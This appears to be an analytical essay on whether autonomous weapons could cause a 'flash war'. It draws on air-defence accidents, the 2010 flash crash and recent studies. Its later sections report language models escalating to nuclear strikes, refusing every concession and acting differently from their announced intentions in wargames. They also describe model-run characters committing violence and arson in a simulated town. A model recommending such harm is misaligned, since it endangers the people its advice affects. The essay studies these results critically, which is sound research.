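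Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and he knew the computer system was new. He also knew that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, so the warning made no strategic sense. The computer did not take this into account. The Patriot crew near Karbala had no such reason for doubt, because a single missile aimed at their position was what they expected from Iraq.

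Petrov's job was to report, while the Patriot crews had to decide whether to fire. Scharre points out that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had passed on the warning. Petrov's case is good evidence for keeping people involved in decisions where they have time and can draw on wider knowledge, but it provides little evidence of how well a person can correct an air-defence system in the last seconds before impact.

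### If the aircraft had belonged to a rival

Britain and the United States handled the loss of the Tornado as allies. The RAF's investigators had access to American witnesses and worked alongside the US Army's inquiry, but still took more than a year to publish their findings. Central Command took 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. A rival that lost an aircraft in a crisis would have to decide how to respond within hours or days, with little access to the evidence and good reason to distrust the other side's account. It would also have lost a crew, which in Lin-Greenberg's wargame made every team willing to use force.

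The F-16 incident could have been worse if the radar had belonged to a rival country. That country might have seen the attack as the start of a campaign against its air defences, while the pilot's government would have believed that he had acted in self-defence.

Past shootdowns suggest that war would still be unlikely. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a fight with Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Relations grew worse, but the two countries did not go to war, and neither did the United States and the Soviet Union over the Korean airliner. The *Vincennes* case also shows that removing automation does not guarantee safety. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew reported the airliner as a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

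In each of those cases the crew shot down one aircraft and stopped. Scharre fears that a fully autonomous system with the same fault could keep firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition. A rival might accept an apology for one lost aircraft, but would be much harder to persuade that the loss of ten was an accident.

### What changed, and what has happened since

The accidents led to reforms. The RAF recommended that aircrews test their identification equipment again after take-off and that every failure trigger a cockpit warning. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists better software for identifying aircraft and satellite radios linking battalions to higher headquarters. Instructors began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. These reforms support Horowitz's view that militaries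 learn to trust a technology about as much as it deserves.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. But Hawley reported a year later that training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

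Greater caution can also weaken a defence. After White's death the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Kahn and colleagues had contrasted the Army with the US Navy, which trains Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, but that culture did not prevent much the same error in December 2024, a month after their paper appeared. The Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18, whose crew ejected, after identifying it as a Houthi cruise missile. According to Task & Purpose, the ship also fired at a second jet, narrowly missing it, and tracked a third without firing. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), in Marine Corps Times, reports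 that the Navy's investigation blamed a rapid series of mistakes and a longer history of rushed training and faulty equipment.

Hawley would keep automatic modes because he accepts that people could not cope with many ballistic missiles arriving at once, the kind of attack the Patriot's automatic mode was built for. Large attacks with cheap drones put similar pressure on crews, but drones are slower than ballistic missiles and often share the sky with friendly aircraft. Defenders will therefore want more automation when friendly aircraft are nearby, which is when the Patriot's worst errors occurred.

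## The 2010 flash crash and the idea of a flash war

Nobody has observed a flash war, the runaway fight between machines that Altmann and Sauer feared. Those who warn of one argue mainly by analogy with financial markets. Scharre, for example, asked in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whether the sudden crashes that trading programs cause might have a military equivalent. The best-known of these crashes took place in New York and Chicago on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

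### How the market fell and recovered

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of American shares had fallen about 2.5 percent. The E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, also had fewer buyers than usual. Orders waiting to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

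The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed what happened next in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The report does not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company's selling program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, although the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

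High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms seldom hold more than a few thousand contracts, so from 2:41 they sold aggressively. Their trading raised the total volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The price of the E-Mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. According to the regulators' report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent in roughly that time. The remaining buy orders totaled about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

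At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were climbing, so the pause worked by giving everyone else a moment to reconsider.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's precaution made sense, but so many stopped or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level.

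At its lowest point the Dow was down 1,010 points, or about 9 percent, for the day, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange. The main indices had already lost over 4 percent before they dropped a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, but writers on flash wars sometimes give the whole day's loss as the size of the sudden fall.

### The dispute over causes

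The exchange, CME Group (2010), rejected the emphasis on one large sale, replying that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini trading. But much of that trading consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so a sale could be a small share of the volume and still exceed demand from buyers who wanted to hold the contracts.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records that identified the account behind each trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders. The study supports the regulators' account but does not independently confirm it, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of its analysis.

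In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. His case is relevant to war because an enemy would have good reason to feed false signals to the other side's software, whereas most traders on the day of the crash were only trying to protect their own money.

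### Two booksellers and a runaway price

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices of two new copies of the textbook *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon and worked out both sellers' pricing rules (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own a copy and wanted enough of a margin to buy one if a customer ordered it.

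Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed. Together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round, which is enough to raise a price from $1 million to $23.7 million in just over 13 rounds. Eisen's laboratory first noticed the book when the more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million, and the price peaked ten rounds later, on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon cut its own to $134.97.

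One seller was thus able to end the spiral without the other's agreement, because bordeebook's program followed prices down as readily as up.

### When an exchange of fire grows or dies out

The same arithmetic gives a simple model of two armed forces exchanging fire. If force A answers each attack with *a* times as many shots as it received, and force B with *b* times as many, each full round multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if this product is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

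| Response factors (*a* and *b*) | Product | A's first attack | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.08 | 100 shots | 216 | 466 | 1,006 |
| 1.2 and 0.7 | 0.84 | 100 shots | 17 | 3 | Less than 1 |

In both rows, force A hits back 20 percent harder than it was hit. The outcome depends on force B, whose software A has never seen, so A could test its own weapons perfectly and still not know which row it was in. Even in the second row, the two sides fire more than 1,000 shots between them before the exchange dies out.

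Sensor errors can make a stable exchange unstable. If each side intends to return only 0.9 times the fire it received, the product of the two response factors is 0.81 and the shooting stops. But if each side's sensors overestimate the other's fire by 20 percent, each factor rises to 1.08 and the product to about 1.17, so the exchange grows even though both governments ordered a reduced response.

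The product of the two factors does not depend on how quickly the rounds happen. With factors of 1.2 and 0.9, the shooting grows tenfold in about 30 rounds. That gives leaders a month to notice and negotiate if each round takes a day, but only half a minute if each takes a second. Amazon's prices grew much more per round than the shooting in this example, but each round took a day.

The selling program of 2010 fits the model too. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the regulators' report, describes a loop in which selling raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Because the program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, it would sell faster only if that volume was more than about 11 times what it had just sold. High-frequency traders who resold the same contracts many times could supply the extra volume.

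The model leaves out a great deal. Real forces do not respond in fixed proportion, and may ignore a single shot but answer the tenth with everything they have. Attacks destroy weapons that would have fired back, which weakens later responses, but the prospect of losing those weapons can also make a commander use them sooner. Escalation often means a new kind of target or weapon, such as an air base instead of a radar, which a count of shots cannot represent. The model also omits politics, so neither side has anything to gain by fighting or stopping.

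### Why war could be worse than a market

Markets have an authority that can halt all trading at once. Altmann and Sauer regard this as a crucial difference from international politics, where nobody can halt both sides. The five-second pause in 2010 came from the exchange's own software, and none of the market-wide circuit breakers, automatic rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, triggered that day. Altmann and Sauer mistakenly credit the recovery to circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities, but their point still holds because no equivalent of the exchange can halt two armies.

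The trouble in individual shares shows what can happen when each participant can halt only its own activity. Firms that stopped trading protected themselves but left the market worse off. A military force that stopped firing would not even protect itself if the enemy kept attacking, so each side would have a reason to leave its weapons on.

Secrecy is another problem. Trading firms hide their programs from each other, but the programs interact in the market every day. According to Altmann and Sauer, small crashes and interventions happen daily, and the safeguards have improved since 2010. Rival armies would be just as secretive but would have little experience of how their weapons interact, because the weapons might monitor each other in peacetime but could not exchange fire as a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that even well-tested systems could produce catastrophic outcomes when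 militaries deploy them together.

Markets can also undo much of the damage from a crash. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts the quick recovery of share prices with the potentially catastrophic harm of a flash war. Exchanges can cancel trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A market crash also limits itself, because low enough prices attract buyers. Heavy losses in war can persuade a government to give up, but they can also make it want revenge, so a pause in the fighting might not return the two sides to where they began.

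The goals developers set for military software could add to the danger. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, argues that a system built to win a battle may favour escalation as the best next step even when it leaves both sides worse off. They compare this to investors selling in a falling market, which protects each investor but deepens the crash.

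### What would slow a war down

Some writers doubt that war will ever move at the speed of software. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". It observes that as armed forces came to depend more on information systems, they had more trouble coordinating and got stuck in longer wars. The war in Ukraine fits this pattern so far. Both sides have used drones that choose their own targets, and the war has lasted nearly five years.

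Weapons also take longer to arrive than an order to sell shares. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 50 kilometres. During that time people could find out whether the launch was a mistake and call the drone back if it had a radio link, which the drones over Zaporizhzhia did not. This objection is strong if software responds only after an attack lands, but weaker if it responds when it detects a launch, because both sides could then send everything they have before the first weapon hits anything.

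The growth that the model predicts stops when ammunition runs out. In the example with factors of 1.2 and 0.9, force A would use up a stock of 5,000 shots in about 21 rounds. That limits a flash war fought with drones alone. But a government that had just lost its drones and still faced an armed enemy might feel more pressure to use its missiles, and people would make that decision in a hurry.

Leaders can order their forces to stop, and most have good reason to, but they might not know in time, and the order might not reach the weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that supervision becomes rubber-stamping when machines act much faster than people can think. In 2010 an automatic rule, rather than human intervention, stopped the fall in the E-Mini, and people used the time it gave them.

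Automation could also help leaders slow down. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it could make military communications harder to disrupt, and a government that trusts its communications has less reason to act early for fear of losing them. But they also expect autonomous weapons to speed up conventional fighting, so they do not predict which effect will be larger.

### Where decisions set the pace

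Removing people from a decision speeds up an exchange significantly only if the decision takes up much of each round. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to decide on a response and the responding drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour. If the target is 50 kilometres away, the response takes 32 minutes with the operator and 30 without, so removing the operator gives little advantage. If the target is 500 metres away, the response takes 138 seconds with the operator and 18 without, and the side that keeps its operator may lose its drones before it can reply.

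The danger is therefore greatest where opposing forces operate close together, as in the encounter between two swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe. Warships shadowing each other in a narrow strait could face the same pressure, particularly if they carry weapons such as lasers that hit almost instantly. The flight time of long-range missiles, by contrast, leaves minutes to check a warning before responding.

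Cyberattacks can reach their targets almost instantly, and Bob Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples of things that move too fast for people. An automated defence that struck back at the apparent source of an intrusion could set off a fast exchange, and it could easily hit an innocent party whose computers the attacker had used. But many serious cyberattacks take months to prepare, so each side would have a limited number ready to use in reply. The worst outcome might come if an automated attack accidentally spread into networks that also serve nuclear forces, because the victim could mistake it for the start of a disarming strike.

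Electronic systems can also mislead each other without any hostile intent, as Postol suspected that neighbouring Patriot radars had done in 2003.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently simulated battles between opposing autonomous forces, but no public simulation from these two years seems to test whether such forces would start fighting by mistake. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In one of its scenarios, a red swarm flies at a valuable target and a blue swarm tries to stop it. The researchers varied the number of drones and the range and firing rate of their weapons, and measured how many red drones survived.

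They found sharp break points between success and failure that were often impossible to predict by intuition or simple calculation. This gives some support to Altmann and Sauer's claim that nobody can foresee how swarms will interact. Unlike a real commander, the researchers could see both sides' rules and rerun the battle as often as they liked. But their simulation cannot show whether two swarms ordered to wait would end up fighting, because red always attacks.

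Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, put a language model in charge of each of two robot teams. The defending model could tell its robots to guard, scout, capture an intruder or destroy it. Capture needed two robots and kept both intact, while destruction needed one and used it up. The model therefore chose how much force to use as the situation changed, a small version of a decision to escalate.

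However, the researchers had fixed each team's mission in advance, so the attackers really were attacking. Each robot could see only part of the arena, but it detected everything in view perfectly. The simulation therefore leaves out false alarms like the glint of sunlight in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

The clearest chains of retaliation come from a non-military simulation, *Emergence World* (2026), in which language models controlled the inhabitants of a virtual town. When Grok models controlled every inhabitant, one punched another within hours, the victim hit back at once, and cycles of violence, threats and theft continued throughout the run.

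Testing a system by itself may not be enough, because the same software can behave differently when it meets software it has not met before. An inhabitant controlled by Claude committed no violations in 1,826 actions in a town where everyone else also ran on Claude. In a town with several kinds of model, a neighbour controlled by Gemini burned down the Claude character's home twice, and the Claude character then threatened the neighbour. One threat in return for two fires is a mild response, with a factor well below 1 in the terms of the model. These characters conversed and acted over days, so the result provides no evidence about reactions within a fraction of a second.

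*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that language models have also threatened nuclear strikes in wargames, but the models played national leaders rather than weapons.

### A circuit breaker for war

After the crash, American regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The Chicago exchange now has a rule that can halt trading in a contract when its price moves too far within a set time, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*.

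Brown, a US Army battalion commander, and his two co-authors, including the former bond trader Hamilton, want something similar for war. Their proposed measure of escalation would combine, for example, growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this measure. If fighting grew too quickly, the breakers on both sides would pause or reduce attacks but leave surveillance running so that commanders could see what was happening. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center also mentions automated warnings that could pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk.

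The proposal is hard to apply because, as the three authors acknowledge, no one is in charge of a battlefield. A financial exchange measures prices itself and can stop all its traders at the same instant. Two armies would have to measure the fighting separately, despite jamming and deception, and their circuit breakers might trip at different times. An attacker could stay just below the threshold, or fake a surge in fighting to switch off the other side's weapons. The three authors think a defender should accept some tactical defeats to lower the risk of a wider war. Few governments would promise that to an enemy whose software they cannot inspect.

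Restarting after a pause would be difficult too. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend following a trading pause with a coordinated reopening, so that nobody gains by returning first. Without an agreed procedure, two forces coming out of a pause would each have a reason to shoot immediately.

Altmann and Sauer consider a simpler arrangement in which states would limit or rule out encounters between their autonomous forces, especially swarms. Keeping these forces far apart would lengthen each round of action and reaction, giving people time to intervene. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would agree, because the military disadvantage would be too great.

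A government could also limit its own weapons without an agreement. It could program them never to answer with more than a set fraction of the fire they received, and to stop after a fixed number of shots until a person authorized more. In the model, a force with a factor of 0.8 will end an exchange with an enemy whose factor is 1.2, because the product, 0.96, is less than 1. The force would lose some weapons it might have saved by firing more. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that officers can tolerate such losses when the weapons have no crew, so this limit is more realistic for cheap drones than for a warship with 300 sailors.

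## Simulated crises in which machines decide

Even when a weapon's return fire is limited, someone must still decide when to send it and what it should attack. Researchers have studied such decisions in simulated crises. In some, people play governments whose forces include many autonomous systems, and in others, language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play the governments. The models act as commanders or advisers, never as weapons, but they are relevant here because similar software could one day give orders to autonomous forces or advise the officers who do.

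### RAND's war over a blockade

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an early wargame in which all sides had AI and autonomous systems. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. The lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

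China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on much of its equipment. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent uncrewed craft into danger. Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank:

1. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised Chinese commanders. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
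2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on a fully autonomous setting. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare, which sank a Japanese cargo ship with no crew.
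5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with people on board, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

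Wong had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's wargames on drone shootdowns, though the RAND game also shows how players can stop holding back when they lose machines. Fukuda thinks China may have seen attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, but those attacks led the allies to kill a submarine crew.

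RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is hard to see in Fukuda's account, where the main steps are a blockade, a submarine campaign and a retaliatory missile attack, which governments would normally have hours or days to consider. The account better supports RAND's conclusion that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals of de-escalation. Signals can also be hard for people to read. A blockade is partly a message, and the American players could not work out what the lone destroyer meant.

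Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, although a real rival might never notice the change.

RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, because commanders can hold back and losing machines kills no one. It thought escalation was most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. However, the safer arrangement put the United States and Japan at a military disadvantage, as they spent much of the game reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government that noticed this might delegate more decisions to machines, which is the competitive pressure that Altmann and Sauer described.

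### What one game can show

RAND called its report exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely any of these events are. RAND did not run a comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis with human-operated forces, so nobody can say whether autonomy caused the missile attack. The players also had to imagine how future AI would behave, so the strange blockade shows what they found plausible, and real software might act quite differently.

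A single game can still reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Researchers need repeated games and a control group to measure how common such a danger is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. Players with at least ten years' experience in national security received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI.

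People do not always delegate when they have the chance. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which he and other players in Washington acted as Chinese generals. They could switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire at threats. It had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, which supports Horowitz's view that leaders want to keep control. The system still malfunctioned and killed American troops, but the designers had scripted this accident, so it is not evidence of how well human approval works.

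### Language models in command

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations and scored how escalatory their actions were. Most of the five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer crises. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and the other a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

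In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also gave any nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three rungs more severe than the one chosen, and only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

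Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the 21 games, or all but one, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. In the exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The 95 percent may slightly overstate actual use, because it counts every move from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of the higher rungs are threats.

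All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases were accidents that followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

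GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. When there was a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole reason for the change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

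The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model ever chose any of them. Nuclear threats and attacks did not often deter opponents either. The opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level move.

### The same model in three tests

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other experiments, which suggest that a model's use of nuclear weapons depends heavily on what the test rewards.

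Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of an invented contest over a resource. Each model advised a country that had armed its nuclear weapons against an opponent with none. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. In one version the country was already winning and did not need to launch, but GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all 30 English runs.

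Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what real states should do in scenarios written by two experts in international relations. The 76 scenarios about escalation each offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The test had no opponent and no winner. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

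| Test | What the model decided | What nuclear use gained | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Moves over up to 40 turns | Territory, which decided the winner | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | One move after a fixed history | Certain victory without retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |

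Part of the difference arises because one test measures nuclear use per game and another measures it per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take a chance of about 9 percent per decision. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the chance would change as a crisis got worse. But it shows that advice that looks safe in a single answer may not be safe over a long crisis, and that nuclear use was more common in Payne's games than their length alone explains.

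### Models compared with people

None of these three experiments included human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were compared with people varied between models and depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The result is therefore less clear-cut than Payne's account of it, which is that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

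A game at George Mason University in December 2023 had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a human team and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately played senior American officials in a crisis over Taiwan, each against people playing China. The human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 preferred diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwanese island groups to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

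Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the Chinese team to attack. If so, a model that never escalates could also make war more likely, by failing to deter an attack. But this was one game, and the people playing China were Americans who had heard some of the human team's discussions. GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it received. Rivera and colleagues had also tested GPT-4 in a study that found escalation in most models, so the same model can look aggressive or timid depending on the game.

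These studies are less independent than they seem. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover wargaming programme, co-wrote the Rivera et al. and Lamparth et al. papers, and the George Mason game used a scenario adapted from her programme.

### Objections to the experiments

A model may treat a simulated nuclear crisis as a puzzle because nobody dies in it. Touchent presented the decision as part of an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. A person playing a board game under those rules might well launch too. Jensen and colleagues came closer to real decisions by naming real states and basing their scenarios on research into past crises, and military officers who reviewed a sample judged all of it valid. Even so, no experiment can make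 the stakes real, and this limit also applies to RAND's game, which had human players.

A model's answer also depends on chance and on how the question is worded. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike led three of the eight models to choose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

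The language a model reasons in can matter more. In the version of Touchent's test where the country was already winning, a newer Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English, the model launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

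Payne's 21 games were spread over seven scenarios with little repetition, so some of the "personalities" he describes could be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain patterns that appeared in nearly every game, such as the refusal to concede. Inconsistent behaviour is also a danger in itself if officers use a model for advice.

The rules of a game can also encourage escalation. Payne's models had plenty of peaceful options, but his scoring favoured force. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent. Threats of a strategic attack counted at full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models could not see the numbers attached to each option, but they saw the results of every turn. In one scenario they read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that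 the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered".

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot have dictated the outcome. This is a good defence of the differences he found between models but a weaker one of the 95 percent figure, because the rules could still have pushed every model towards escalation. Running the same games with a heavy penalty for nuclear use would help to show whether they did.

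Jensen and colleagues checked their list of options by adding "none of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics in the test, reviewers found that most of the alternatives models proposed matched an option already on the list, often with conditions attached.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Touchent's results fit this explanation, since the models often raised moral objections when reasoning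 in Japanese, although the instructions contained none. Training otherwise identical models on different texts would be a better test. Even if Panda and Reddie are right, the results matter in practice, because a model that an army bought would probably have been trained on the same texts.

They also argue that a game between models provides evidence about the models but almost none about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a fair criticism of using such games to test theories of deterrence, as Payne partly does, but it matters less if the aim is to find out what the software would recommend.

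The last objection is that no military is known to let a language model make such decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch, but that AI could make people more likely to start a war, for example through miscalculation. Payne himself says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

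Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions, and that American forces widely used Claude in their bombing campaign against Iran. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether AI belongs in nuclear command.

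Jensen and colleagues' list omits two nuclear powers, North Korea and Israel. Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the states most tempted by automation, and the models gave their most aggressive advice when advising it. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the temptation to automate and the aggressive advice would be a bad combination if North Korea ever relied on such a model.

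### Where the human and machine games agree

Players misunderstood signals in both kinds of game. RAND's American players could not understand the Chinese AI's blockade. Payne's models followed each other's words and actions closely, which partly contradicts RAND's expectation that machines would have trouble understanding signals, but they could still draw the wrong conclusion. Before one final turn, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat.

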